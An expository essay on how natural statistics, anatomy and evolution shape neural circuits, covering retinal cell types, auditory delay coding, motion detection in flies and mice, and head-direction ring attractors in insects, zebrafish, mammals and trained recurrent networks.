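In suitable units, a coarse, fast wave ($k=1$, $\omega=4$) has a power of 1/16, and so does a fine, slow one ($k=4$, $\omega=1$). A fine, fast wave ($k=4$, $\omega=4$) has only 1/256. A single cell type that carried both of the stronger waves would also have to cover the fine, fast ones, which have little power. With two types, a few cells with large fields can carry the coarse, fast waves, while many cells with small fields carry the fine, slow ones. These are the properties of parasol and midget cells, respectively. When Ocko and colleagues allowed the cells to signal only by firing more, each type split further into ON and OFF cells.

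The model represents movies with a formula for their power instead of footage from particular habitats. The formula is roughly the same everywhere, so it can't by itself explain differences between animals. It can't explain differences within one retina either. The proportion of midget cells falls from the centre of the primate retina to its edge, and the model reproduces this while using the same formula at every position, so something besides the images must be responsible, such as the number of ganglion cells available for each patch of receptors.

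### A narrower optic nerve

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, directly varied the anatomy of artificial networks that they trained to name the objects in small pictures. The first layers represented the retina and the later ones the brain's visual areas. The retina's output passed through a layer representing the optic nerve, whose units learned oriented fields when it had as many channels as the other layers. With only a few channels, they learned round centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared in the next stage, as they do in the cortex.

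The pictures and the task stayed the same. A channel in such a network is one filter repeated across the whole image. A likely reason for the result is that a single channel of vertical-edge detectors would lose horizontal edges, while a channel of round receptive fields passes on edges of every orientation. A network with many channels can use a separate one for each orientation.

The cost function that Gupta and colleagues used behaves similarly. If $\lambda$ is zero, wide fields carry no extra penalty, and the best field for the same mouse scenes is an oriented, Gabor-like filter. The round field is best only when $\lambda$ is large enough. The best set of features for natural images therefore depends on how many cells can carry the signal and how wide an area each can cover, the kind of limits that Bosch and colleagues include in an animal's or a network's Umwelt. Two networks trained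 on identical data can differ for the same reason.

When the model had few layers after the optic nerve, its retina picked out particular features and discarded much of the rest of the image, but with more layers it passed on a nearly linear copy and left the analysis to them. Lindsey and colleagues predicted that the retinas of small vertebrates such as frogs and salamanders should extract features directly useful for behaviour, whereas primate retinas should mostly transmit the scene. The model's task, sorting pictures into categories, is a poor stand-in for what frogs do with vision, but physiologists can measure the predicted difference between species.

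### Head size and the direction of sounds

In hearing, an animal's own body affects the statistics of its input. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and many neurons respond most strongly to a particular delay between the ears. Nicol Harper and David McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, calculated which set of preferred delays would let an animal judge natural delays most accurately. The best set depends on the sound's frequency and on the size of the head, which limits the delay.

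For a pure tone, a neuron's response rises and falls once per cycle. A simple version is

$$R(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \cos 2\pi f(\tau - \tau_0)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the delay, $\tau_0$ the neuron's preferred delay and $f$ the frequency. If the longest possible delay is $\tau_{\max}$, natural delays run from $-\tau_{\max}$ to $\tau_{\max}$ and cover $2f\tau_{\max}$ cycles. Rough values for three animals are:

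| Animal | Longest delay in milliseconds | Frequency in hertz | Cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerbil | 0.13 | 500 | 0.13 |
| Human | 0.7 | 400 | 0.56 |
| Barn owl | 0.2 | 5,000 | 2 |

A gerbil neuron that prefers a delay of zero gives almost no information about the direction of a 500-hertz sound, because its response stays between 96 and 100 per cent of the maximum wherever the sound comes from. If it prefers a delay of a quarter of a cycle, or 0.5 milliseconds, its response varies with direction from about 30 to 70 per cent. The gerbil's head is too small to produce that delay, but the steep side of the neuron's response curve falls within the natural range. The best code for a small head and low frequencies therefore has two groups of neurons, one for each side, with preferred delays outside that range. In the owl, natural delays cover two whole cycles, and preferred delays spread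 evenly across the range work better.

Recordings match both predictions. Many low-frequency neurons in gerbils and guinea pigs respond most strongly to delays that the animals' heads can't produce, while the preferred delays of barn owl neurons cover the natural range. For people, Harper and McAlpine predicted that preferred delays would form two groups below about 400 hertz and spread evenly above it. Nobody has the single-neuron recordings from the human brainstem needed to settle this, and brain scans can test it only indirectly.

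Gerbils and owls are also only distantly related, so inherited differences in their circuits could account for some of the contrast. Testing high and low frequencies within one species would avoid that problem. The surroundings matter little here, since a gerbil and an owl in the same field hear the same sounds but receive different delays. The input statistics depend on the animal's body, so comparing habitats can't fully separate the effects of the statistics from those of the body.

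### Old cell types in new proportions

Unlike the models of the retina, evolution doesn't start from scratch. *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* (Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues, 2023) compared gene activity in single retinal cells from 17 vertebrates, from lampreys to humans. In the 16 species with jaws, bipolar cells resembled the bipolar cells of other species more closely than they resembled other classes of cell in the same animal. The study also grouped individual cell types across mammals. Counting each species separately, it identified 408 ganglion cell types, and 81 per cent of them matched mainly one of 21 shared groups. Among bipolar cell types, 91 per cent matched mainly one shared group.

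The method removes much of the difference between species before it looks for matches, which could exaggerate their similarity. But the most surprising match passed several independent checks. Hahn and colleagues matched midget and parasol cells with four types of mouse cell called alpha cells. Midget cells make up more than 80 per cent of human ganglion cells, and biologists had thought that only primates had them. The matched cells agree in whether they respond to light or dark, how long their responses last and which bipolar cells supply them, although the matching procedure used none of this information. Among all 3.6 million possible sets of four mouse types, the alpha cells ranked second, behind a set that made no biological sense.

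The mouse counterparts of midget cells have large receptive fields and make up only about 2 per cent of ganglion cells. Midget cells therefore probably descend from a type in the common ancestor of mammals, and became smaller and far more numerous in primates. Ocko and colleagues may have explained why having both types is useful, but the type didn't arise separately in each species that has it. A formula that describes movies in general also can't explain a fortyfold difference between species in how common the cells are. Hahn and colleagues suggest that primates do their complex visual processing in the cortex, which needs a sharp and relatively unprocessed picture. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues found in networks with many later layers.

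Cell types seem to have evolved more freely near the retina's output. Mammals have three or four types of light receptor and about 14 types of bipolar cell, and these numbers vary little between species. The number of ganglion cell types averages 29 and varies widely. Even there, many changes are in the proportions of cell types. *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* (2025) compares the house mouse with *Rhabdomys*, an African mouse active by day. Nearly every retinal cell type in one has a counterpart in the other, but the two differ in how common the types are and in how they encode what they see.

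## Motion detection in flies and mammals

House mice and *Rhabdomys* inherited nearly all their retinal cell types from a common ancestor, so comparing them can't show whether a neural circuit evolves more than once. Flies and mice are a better test because their last common ancestor lived about 550 million years ago and probably had no image-forming eyes. Yet both have neurons that respond to motion in one direction but not the opposite one. *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision* (Borst and Helmstaedter, 2015) reports striking similarities between the pathways that produce these responses. Researchers dispute whether flies and mice evolved the same circuit or do the same calculation with different circuits.

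### Two ways to compute direction

A light sensor measures the brightness of one point. When a bright bar crosses that point, its signal rises and falls in the same way whether the bar moves left or right. Only the order in which the bar reaches different points reveals its direction, so a motion detector needs at least two sensors and a way to compare their signals over time.

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed such a detector in 1956, after studying how a weevil perceives motion. It delays the signal from sensor $A$ by a time $\tau$ and multiplies it by the current signal from its neighbour $B$. It then subtracts the mirror image of this product:

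$$R(t) = A(t-\tau)\,B(t) - A(t)\,B(t-\tau)$$

Suppose a pulse of light of strength 1 reaches $A$ first and $B$ one delay later. When it reaches $B$, the delayed signal from $A$ is also 1, so the first product is 1. The mirror product is 0, because $A$ is dark again and $B$ was dark one delay earlier, so the output is $+1$. If the pulse travels from $B$ to $A$, the mirror product is 1 and the output is $-1$.

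Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different scheme in 1965 to explain their recordings from the rabbit's retina. Their detector passes on the signal from $A$ unless a delayed signal from $B$ vetoes it:

$$V(t) = A(t)\,\big[1 - B(t-\tau)\big]$$

| Stimulus | Correlator | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, then $B$ one delay later | $+1$ | 1 |
| $B$, then $A$ one delay later | $-1$ | 0 |
| $A$ alone | 0 | 1 |
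| $B$ alone | 0 | 0 |

Experimenters can use the table to tell the schemes apart in a real neuron by flashing each point alone and then both in sequence. If motion in the preferred direction produces more than the sum of the separate responses, the neuron enhances that direction, as a correlator does. If motion in the opposite direction produces less than the sum, the neuron suppresses it, as a veto does.

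Both schemes also work best at one speed. If the pulse takes twice the delay to travel between the sensors, the correlator's output is 0 and the veto comes too early. Real neurons spread their signals over time, so their responses fall off more gradually on either side of the best speed.

### The fly's pathway

The fly's light receptors signal to the optic lobe, where the pathway divides at the first relay. L1 cells feed a channel for increases in brightness (ON), and L2 cells feed one for decreases (OFF). After more relay cells, the ON channel reaches the T4 cells and the OFF channel reaches the T5 cells. None of the neurons before T4 and T5 responds more strongly to one direction of motion than to others, according to *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*.

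Each point in the fly's view has four T4 and four T5 cells, one of each type for forward, backward, upward and downward motion. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes how their fibres end in four layers of the lobula plate, the last part of the optic lobe, one for each direction. There they excite large tangential cells, which add up motion across much of the visual field. Small relay cells carry inhibition from the neighbouring layer, which represents the opposite direction. When researchers silenced T4 and T5, the tangential cells lost all their responses to motion, as Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues (2017) recount in *Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity*.

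Mauss and colleagues also describe an experiment that flashed light at single points of the fly's eye while a glowing dye showed the activity of T4 cells. The cells combined the mechanisms of the two rival models, enhancing motion in the preferred direction on one side of the receptive field and suppressing the opposite motion on the other side. In simulations, only this combination tuned the cell as sharply as a real T4 cell. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, reconstructed the connections onto T4 cells and found more complex inputs than either model has, with the probable excitatory and inhibitory contacts on different parts of the cell's branches.

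### The mouse's pathway

In the mouse retina, ON and OFF bipolar cells excite both direction-selective ganglion cells and starburst amacrine cells. Starburst cells have no output fibre and release their chemical signals from the ends of the branches that spread out from the cell body.

Each starburst branch responds most strongly to motion from the cell body towards its tip. Much of this preference arises because signals take time to travel along the thin branch. For example, a signal might take 10 milliseconds to travel from an inner input to an outer one. If light reaches the outer input 10 milliseconds after the inner one, the two signals coincide there and add up. If the light moves inwards at the same speed, the signals are 20 milliseconds apart at the outer point, so their combined peak is lower.

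A ganglion cell receives inhibition mainly from the branches that point in the direction it does not prefer. For example, a cell that prefers motion towards the nose connects to branches that point away from the nose. Motion away from the nose activates these branches, which release the inhibitory chemical GABA and prevent the ganglion cell from firing. This resembles the veto that Barlow and Levick proposed, except that the inhibition is selective for direction.

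### How far the likeness goes

Borst and Helmstaedter list three features that motion detection in flies and mammals shares. Both process light and dark in parallel channels and compare signals that have different time courses, and in both, the channels then converge on cells that prefer one of four directions. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes Borst as assuming that the circuit is "the best-possible computation of motion directions by neurons", with the fewest cells and the least energy.

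The details differ more than this list suggests:

| | Fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| First unit that prefers a direction | a whole T4 or T5 cell | one branch of a starburst cell |
| Likely source of the delay | input cells that respond at different speeds | travel time along the branch |
| Main effect of that unit on the next cell | excitation | inhibition |

The source of the delay is the most disputed part of the comparison. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, found that bipolar cells with long-lasting and short-lived responses connect to starburst branches at different distances from the starburst cell body. That would give the mouse an arrangement close to the fly's. But Mauss and colleagues report that a later reconstruction cast doubt on this clear division, and that two sets of recordings showed no difference in timing between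 the inputs. Mauss and colleagues consider the shared mechanisms convergent solutions to a general problem, and attribute the differences to the animals' anatomy, physiology and behaviour.

Even mammals don't all use the same wiring. The excitatory inputs to a mouse's starburst cell lie mostly on the inner parts of its branches, while those to a rabbit's cover the whole length. Simulations suggest that both arrangements work but suit different speeds. Rabbits have larger eyes, so the image of the same moving object crosses the retina faster. *The vertebrate retina* calls this comparison perhaps one of the most compelling studies of how neural computation evolves. The comparison also weakens the case for a single best circuit.

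Evidence from zebrafish weakens the link between starburst cells and motion detection. Zebrafish have starburst cells too, which makes the cell type at least 400 million years old (Yoshimatsu and Baden, 2024, *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*). In zebrafish larvae, though, the cells are only weakly selective for direction, which may be a limit of the measurements. If the weak selectivity is real, starburst cells evolved for some other purpose, and the mammalian line later relied on them to detect motion. Fish do have direction-selective ganglion cells, but nobody knows whether their circuit is related to the mammalian one.

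Flies and mice have converged on neurons that prefer one direction of motion and on the general method of comparing signals across space and time, but their circuits use different parts and connect them differently.

### Shared errors and three-point correlations

An illusion provides further evidence that flies and people do a similar calculation. If a bright spot (contrast $+1$) turns dark (contrast $-1$) as it jumps from $A$ to $B$, the correlator multiplies $+1$ by $-1$ and signals motion in the wrong direction. Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, note that people and invertebrates both make this mistake and trace it in flies to T4 and T5. This shared mistake is stronger evidence of a similar calculation than correct responses to ordinary motion, which any working motion detector would give.

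The correlator also cannot tell a moving light edge from a moving dark one, because two dark points give the same product as two bright ones. The product of three contrasts keeps the sign, since $(-1)^3 = -1$. Triple products are useful only if light and dark are distributed differently, because otherwise the positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose four points have a contrast of $-1$ and a fifth has $+4$. The average contrast is 0, but the average of the cubes is $(-4 + 64)/5 = 12$. Natural scenes are lopsided in this way, with a few very bright points among many slightly dark ones.

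Chen, Mandel and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability*, note that animals of different phyla use both pairwise and triple correlations. Simulations suggest that they do so because triple correlations improve estimates of velocity. When researchers slid natural photographs past model detectors with the fly's coarse sampling, adding one kind of triple correlation improved the estimate by about 43 per cent, while adding a second pair of points improved it by only 11 per cent. At human resolution, triple correlations improved it by about 17 per cent and a second pair by 50, so people have less to gain from triple correlations than flies do.

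To find out whether animals use triple correlations, the researchers made flickering black-and-white patterns that contained them but had, on average, no pairwise correlations, so an ordinary correlator would not respond. Twelve tethered flies walked on an air-supported ball surrounded by screens. Flies turn to follow motion, and they also turned in response to these patterns, up to about 20 per cent as strongly as they did for pairwise patterns. When the researchers swapped black and white, the flies turned the other way.

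Nine people also saw the patterns move. After they had watched light edges drift one way and dark edges the other, one of the patterns seemed to move in the opposite direction. Watching light edges alone had the same effect, but watching dark edges alone had none, which suggests that people also process the motion of light and dark edges partly separately.

The similarity between flies and humans supports the view that the statistics of natural scenes shape what both visual systems compute. It provides little evidence about the human circuit, because the human data come from perceptual experiments and scalp recordings. A brain also does not need a special mechanism that multiplies three signals, since separate channels that respond differently to light and dark could produce the same effect.

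### Is the ON and OFF split inherited?

In both flies and vertebrates, the light and dark channels separate at the first synapse after the light receptors, as *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways* points out. An early animal could have used this split even without forming images, for instance to tell a passing shadow from the return of the light. Flies and vertebrates might therefore have inherited the split from a common ancestor.

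Differences in mechanism suggest that flies and vertebrates evolved separate pathways for light and dark independently. In vertebrates, ON bipolar cells reverse the sign of the receptors' signal and OFF bipolar cells keep it, so the two respond to light in opposite ways. In flies, the L1 and L2 neurons respond to light in the same way, and opposite responses appear only in the next relay. The octopus, which is more closely related to flies than to vertebrates, separates light from dark later still, in the brain.

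The split may recur because different animals share a need to signal both kinds of change quickly and with little energy. A cell that signalled one kind by firing more and the other by firing less would have to keep firing when nothing changed. The cell types in Ocko and colleagues' model retina split in this way too. Other senses have similar splits, which makes separate origins more plausible. To count the origins on a family tree, as with camera eyes, researchers would need recordings from many more invertebrates.

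Inheritance may still explain why the two halves of the fly's motion detection system are alike. *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways* proposes that T4 and T5 cells are evolutionary siblings, in which case their similar wiring would be a single solution used twice in the same animal.

### A network with the fly's wiring

If the task of detecting motion were enough to determine the circuit, a network trained only on that task should develop the fly's neurons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tested what the task and the wiring each contribute in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They modeled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. A connectome, which is a map of neural connections made with electron microscopes, determined which neurons connected and how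 many synapses (contact points) they shared.

In the model, all neurons of one type had the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to learn: how fast each type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Without the connectome there would have been more than a million. Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate motion in video without using recordings from flies. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies.

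Taken together, these models gave the correct preference for light or dark in all 32 cell types for which experimenters had established it. They also made T4 selective for moving light edges and T5 for moving dark ones. Lappalainen and colleagues then removed some of the constraints:

| Constraints on the model | Light or dark preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
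| full wiring and training | correct | correct | correct |
| full wiring, no training | correct | poor | poor |
| training, with the neurons' connections and their signs but no synapse counts | correct | correct | poor |
| training, with only the connections between cell types | poor | poor | poor |

Whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory largely determines which cells prefer light. The model needs both training and a map of which neurons connect to become direction selective, and it also needs synapse counts to get each cell's preferred direction right. Training with only a rough outline of the wiring did not recover the fly's neurons, which is evidence that the task alone does not determine the circuit.

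Even with the full wiring, the 50 models did not all reach the same solution. The T4 cells that prefer upward motion in real flies preferred upward motion in one group of models, downward motion in another and no direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did best, but by at most about 1 per cent. In the group that preferred downward motion, two types of inhibitory input cell had swapped their preferences for light and dark.

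In the models, T4 cells suppressed responses to motion in the wrong direction but did not enhance responses to motion in the preferred one, which agrees with recordings of the cells' voltage. The experiment that found both effects had measured calcium, which rises steeply once the voltage is high enough, so the enhancement may arise when voltage is converted to calcium. The models leave out direct electrical connections between neurons, and the best group of models got the response of one input to T5 wrong.

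Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works because each fly neuron connects to few others. To test this, they copied the pattern of connections from an artificial network that recognises handwritten digits, trained the copy on the same task and compared the responses of the neurons in the two networks. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 at every density. Without such estimates, the neurons of two densely connected networks can therefore respond quite differently even when the networks share a wiring diagram and a task.

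## Head-direction circuits in insects, vertebrates and trained networks

A motion detector needs almost no memory because it compares signals that arrive a fraction of a second apart. Keeping track of heading, the direction an animal is facing, requires much more memory. In the dark, with no landmarks, the brain has to hold the last heading while the animal stands still and change it by the right amount whenever the animal turns. This is part of path integration, which is tracking one's position or heading by adding up one's own movements.

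Heading is circular, so 359 degrees is as close to 0 as 1 degree is. In 1990 Jeffrey Taube and colleagues described cells in rats that each fire when the animal faces one particular direction, wherever it is. A few years later theorists proposed that a circuit called a ring attractor could make cells fire this way. Others have since extended the circuit to two dimensions to explain how animals track position. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If grid cells are the answer, what is the question?*, consider the fruit fly the most beautiful confirmation of the ring attractor.

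### A ring of eight neurons

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analyse a simple version. Take eight neurons whose preferred headings $\theta_j$ are 45 degrees apart, and connect neuron $k$ to neuron $j$ with the strength

$$w_{jk} = \tfrac{1}{8}\big[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j - \theta_k)\big]$$

The first term, $J_I$, is negative and inhibits every neuron equally. The second term makes neurons with similar preferences excite each other and neurons with opposite preferences inhibit each other. Every neuron also receives the same constant drive $c$, which carries no information about heading. A neuron's activity is the total of its inputs, or zero if the total is negative.

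In the table, $J_E = 4$, $J_I = -2$, $c = 0.60$, and the ring's activity is centred on 0 degrees. The second column gives the connection strength between two neurons whose preferred directions differ by the angle in the first column. The other two columns describe a neuron whose preferred direction is that angle away from 0 degrees.

| Difference | Connection strength | Input from the ring | Activity |
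|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 90° | −0.25 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.60 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 180° | −0.75 | −1.60 | 0 |

The central neuron receives 0.40 from the ring and 0.60 from the constant drive, which together equal its current activity. The same holds for the other neurons, apart from rounding, so this bump of activity sustains itself. Equal activity in all eight neurons does not last, because any neuron that becomes slightly more active than the rest increases its neighbours' activity and suppresses neurons on the far side of the ring.

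The bump can also sit between neurons. When it is centered at 22.5 degrees, the neurons at 0 and 45 degrees have an activity of 0.85 and the next neuron on either side has 0.35. This pattern also sustains itself, as does one for every other angle between neurons. If a disturbance distorts the bump, it recovers its shape, but nothing pushes it back to its old position. The circuit is called a ring attractor because its stable patterns form a circle, with each pattern representing one heading.

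### Turn cells

Two more sets of eight neurons, the turn cells, move the bump. One set fires more when the animal turns clockwise and the other when it turns anticlockwise. Each turn cell receives input from the ring neuron with the same preferred heading and sends its output to the next ring neuron in its set's preferred turning direction.

Suppose headings increase clockwise and the bump is at 0 degrees. When the animal turns clockwise, the clockwise cells copy the bump's activity and send it one place along, so the input is strongest at 45 degrees and the bump moves there. The bump then drives the next clockwise cells, which move it towards 90 degrees. Faster turns strengthen this input and move the bump faster. When the animal stops turning, the clockwise and counterclockwise cells fire equally, their effects cancel, and the bump stays where it is.

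Some cells of this kind are hard to do without. Suppose a circuit stores the heading $\psi$ as the two numbers $\cos\psi$ and $\sin\psi$. If the animal turns at speed $v$, the first number has to change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\cos\psi = -v\,\sin\psi$$

which is the turning speed multiplied by a number that depends on the heading. Neurons that only add up their inputs can't produce this product, so somewhere in the circuit there must be cells whose activity depends on both.

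### The fly's compass

The ellipsoid body is a doughnut-shaped structure in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) recorded the activity of cells that connect to its 16 wedges. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on an air-supported ball that controlled a surrounding display. At any moment, one bump of activity covered about five or six wedges. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* gives the bump's width at half height as about 82 degrees with a single bar on the display and 85 degrees with a panorama.

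The bump of activity moved round the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. It also followed the fly's turns in darkness and persisted when the fly stopped, which would not happen in a row of cells driven directly by the eyes. To find out how the cells influence one another, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) used light to alter their activity. They concluded that the circuit works like a ring with local excitation and uniform inhibition. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* that such experiments reveal the net effect of one cell on another, which may pass through intermediate cells.

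The compass cells carry the bump from the ellipsoid body to the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure. Turn cells carry it back to a place slightly further round the ellipsoid body, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which half of the bridge the cells come from. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* shows that this loop moves the bump in darkness, and Jonathan Green and colleagues (2017) found that inhibiting the turn cells impairs the tracking of heading. Theorists had proposed this arrangement for rats more than twenty years earlier.

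It is less certain how the fly keeps the bump going between turns. Earlier models needed a third type of cell that sends the bump back from the bridge without shifting it. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* replaces these cells with direct connections between compass cells, which later maps of the fly's wiring revealed, and produces a similar bump. The fly may use either mechanism or both.

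### How few neurons can hold an angle

The fly's compass cells fall into only about eight groups with different preferred headings. Theorists had assumed that such a small ring could store only a few headings. The eight-neuron ring does have this limit if $J_E$ is 6 instead of 4. The bump slides to the nearest neuron's preferred heading, so a stored heading of 20 degrees soon becomes 0. The bump also fails to follow very slow turns, because it gets stuck at each preferred heading.

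Noorman and colleagues proved that a ring of $N$ neurons has $N-3$ values of $J_E$ at which this problem disappears. For eight neurons, these values are about 27, 8, 4, 2.7 and 2.2. At these values the same number of neurons is always active, because one falls silent at the back of the bump just as another becomes active at the front. With this connection rule, as few as four neurons can hold any angle.

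Smaller rings are less robust, however. For a given $J_E$, the tuning error a ring can tolerate grows in proportion to its size, as does its resistance to the noise that makes the bump wander. A ring of 16 neurons would therefore tolerate about twice as much tuning error as a ring of eight.

Noorman and colleagues also recorded from flies walking in darkness. In the flies that tracked their turns best, the bump did not drift towards particular places when the fly stopped, and it followed slow turns smoothly. This suggests that the fly's circuit avoids the expected limits, though not necessarily through precise tuning, since real compass cells have properties that the model leaves out. Nobody has tested how well the system works in freely moving flies.

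### Flies and locusts

Other insects have the same circuit with different details. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) compares the fruit fly with the desert locust. The locust's version of the ellipsoid body is a crescent with two separate ends, and its bridge has 16 compartments instead of the fly's 18. Pisokas and colleagues traced which cells connect to which and found a closed ring of eight units in both animals. In the locust, cells that reach across the middle of the bridge join the two ends.

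A more important difference is that each inhibitory cell in the fly inhibits all the others equally, whereas in the locust each mainly inhibits those on the far side of the ring. Butterflies, bees and dung beetles share the locust's pattern.

Pisokas and colleagues simulated the fly and locust circuits and searched for connection strengths that would sustain a bump of activity. After a sudden change in a landmark's position, the fly's bump could jump to the new heading, and it settled in about half the time the locust's took. The locust's bump moved gradually and was steadier under noise. When they gave the fly's circuit the locust's pattern of inhibition, it became as slow as the locust's. The simulations show that a small change in wiring can make the circuit faster but less stable, though nobody has measured the real connection strengths.

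Even the form of the locust's signal is uncertain. Pisokas and colleagues modeled two bumps along the locust's bridge, one in each half, as in the fly. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* assumes a single bump that uses the whole bridge. In both models, the activity represents one angle.

Insects inherited the central complex from a common ancestor, so flies and locusts count as one evolutionary origin. Their differences show how much the circuit's wiring can change while its function stays the same.

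### Mammals: a ring without a ring-shaped structure

In mammals, the evidence for a ring of head-direction cells comes from the pattern of activity across many cells. Nobody has found the cells themselves arranged in a circle. A recording gives one number per neuron at each moment, so each moment can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For the eight-neuron ring, the points for all headings form a closed loop, because the pattern at 360 degrees is the same as the pattern at 0.

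*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* looks for such a loop in recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum, a part of the cortex, in mice, without using any information about which way the mice were facing. The points formed a one-dimensional loop both while the mice searched for food and during REM sleep. Adrien Peyrache and colleagues (2015) had already found that pairs of cells keep the same relationship in sleep as in waking, and Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) also reported a ring.

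The sleeping mouse isn't turning its head, so connections inside the brain, rather than signals from its movements, must keep the activity on the loop. Those connections may not be among the recorded cells, because a region that receives its input from a ring attractor elsewhere would show the same loop. Noorman and colleagues point out that nobody has been able to measure how mammalian head-direction cells connect to each other.

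### Larval zebrafish

A young zebrafish is nearly transparent, so researchers can record from most of the cells in a brain region at once. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023) held the heads of 31 larvae still and left their tails free. In a typical fish, 50 to 100 cells in the front part of the hindbrain carried a single bump of activity. When a fish tried to swim left or right, the bump moved round by about 47 degrees, close to the angle a free fish turns in one swim. Between swims, the bump stayed in place for tens of seconds.

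Petrucco and colleagues estimated each fish's heading by adding up its attempted turns. Over five-minute periods, the position of the bump tracked this estimate with a median correlation of magnitude 0.72. The fish's heads didn't move, and the bump behaved the same in darkness, so the signal most likely comes from a copy of the motor commands. Visual feedback had no effect in these experiments, but according to *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, later work found that the cells do receive flexible visual input, similar to the fly's.

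The cells lie roughly in a circle, which Petrucco and colleagues believe is the first such layout found in a vertebrate's head-direction system. But they contact one another in a different structure, the interpeduncular nucleus, where their branches spread out along a line. The researchers traced 19 of the cells with an electron microscope. Cells that received signals near the middle of the brain sent them out near the side, and cells that received signals near the side sent them out near the middle. This arrangement could let each cell inhibit those with the opposite heading.

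All the cells in the bump are inhibitory, while the fly's compass cells probably excite their targets. An inhibitory ring can still hold a bump. In the eight-neuron ring, change $J_I$ from −2 to −4 and double the constant drive. Every connection strength falls by 0.25, so the strongest is now zero and the rest are negative. The bump is exactly the same as before, because the extra drive makes up for the extra inhibition:

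| Difference | Strength with $J_I = -2$ | Strength with $J_I = -4$ | Activity in both rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.71 |
| 90° | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.60 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 180° | −0.75 | −1.00 | 0 |

Someone who recorded only the activity of the two rings at rest could not tell them apart.

### Networks trained to integrate turning

Cueva and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track heading and then compared them with animals. Each network had 100 fully connected units with random initial weights. It received the sine and cosine of the initial heading at the start of each trial, and then only the current turning speed. Training reduced the error between its two outputs and the sine and cosine of the true heading over 500 time steps, or 12.5 seconds, and also penalised high activity.

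After training, 12 units were silent. The rest fell into groups like those in the fly. Compass units responded to heading and hardly at all to turning, while two sets of turn units each responded to heading and to turning in one direction. Each group covered all headings. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Turn units excited compass units whose preferred headings were slightly further round in the direction of the turn. The untrained network had no such groups, and a second training algorithm gave similar results.

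To test what each group did, Cueva and colleagues cut its outgoing connections:

| Connections removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| From compass units, while the heading was constant | The bump dissolved, and formed again when they restored the connections |
| From clockwise turn units, while the heading was constant | The bump drifted anticlockwise |
| From both sets of turn units, while the heading was constant | The bump stayed in place |
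| From clockwise turn units, during turns | Clockwise turns moved the bump too little, anticlockwise turns too far |

The trained network's wiring resembles the fly's less closely in its details. Each turn unit excites many compass units, whereas in the fly the connections are one to one. Turn units also inhibit the compass units behind the bump, which nobody had observed in flies. Cueva and colleagues describe their comparison as largely qualitative.

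The training setup determined part of the outcome in advance. The network had to output the sine and cosine of the heading, which trace a circle as the heading changes, so any network that succeeded had to contain that circle in some form. The setup also prevented negative activity, as in real neurons, and used turning speeds that roughly match those of rats and flies. But it did not require separate compass units and turn units, or specify how to connect them.

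That separation depended on the input. Among networks with the same design and task, those trained on fast turns had fewer compass units than those trained on slow turns, because more of their units also responded to turning. Cueva and colleagues suggest that species with different turning habits may differ in the same way.

### What an angle fixes and what it leaves open

To track heading accurately, a circuit needs a different pattern of activity for each heading. The pattern has to change only slightly after a small turn and return to the original after a full turn. Any such set of patterns forms a closed loop that never crosses itself. A computer program can avoid the loop by storing heading as a number that jumps from 360 to 0, but the activity of a population of neurons changes gradually.

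This is why loops appear in such different systems, and why a loop is weak evidence of any deeper similarity. The conditions don't even determine the shape of the bump, which is about 167 degrees wide at half height in zebrafish, roughly twice as wide as in the fly.

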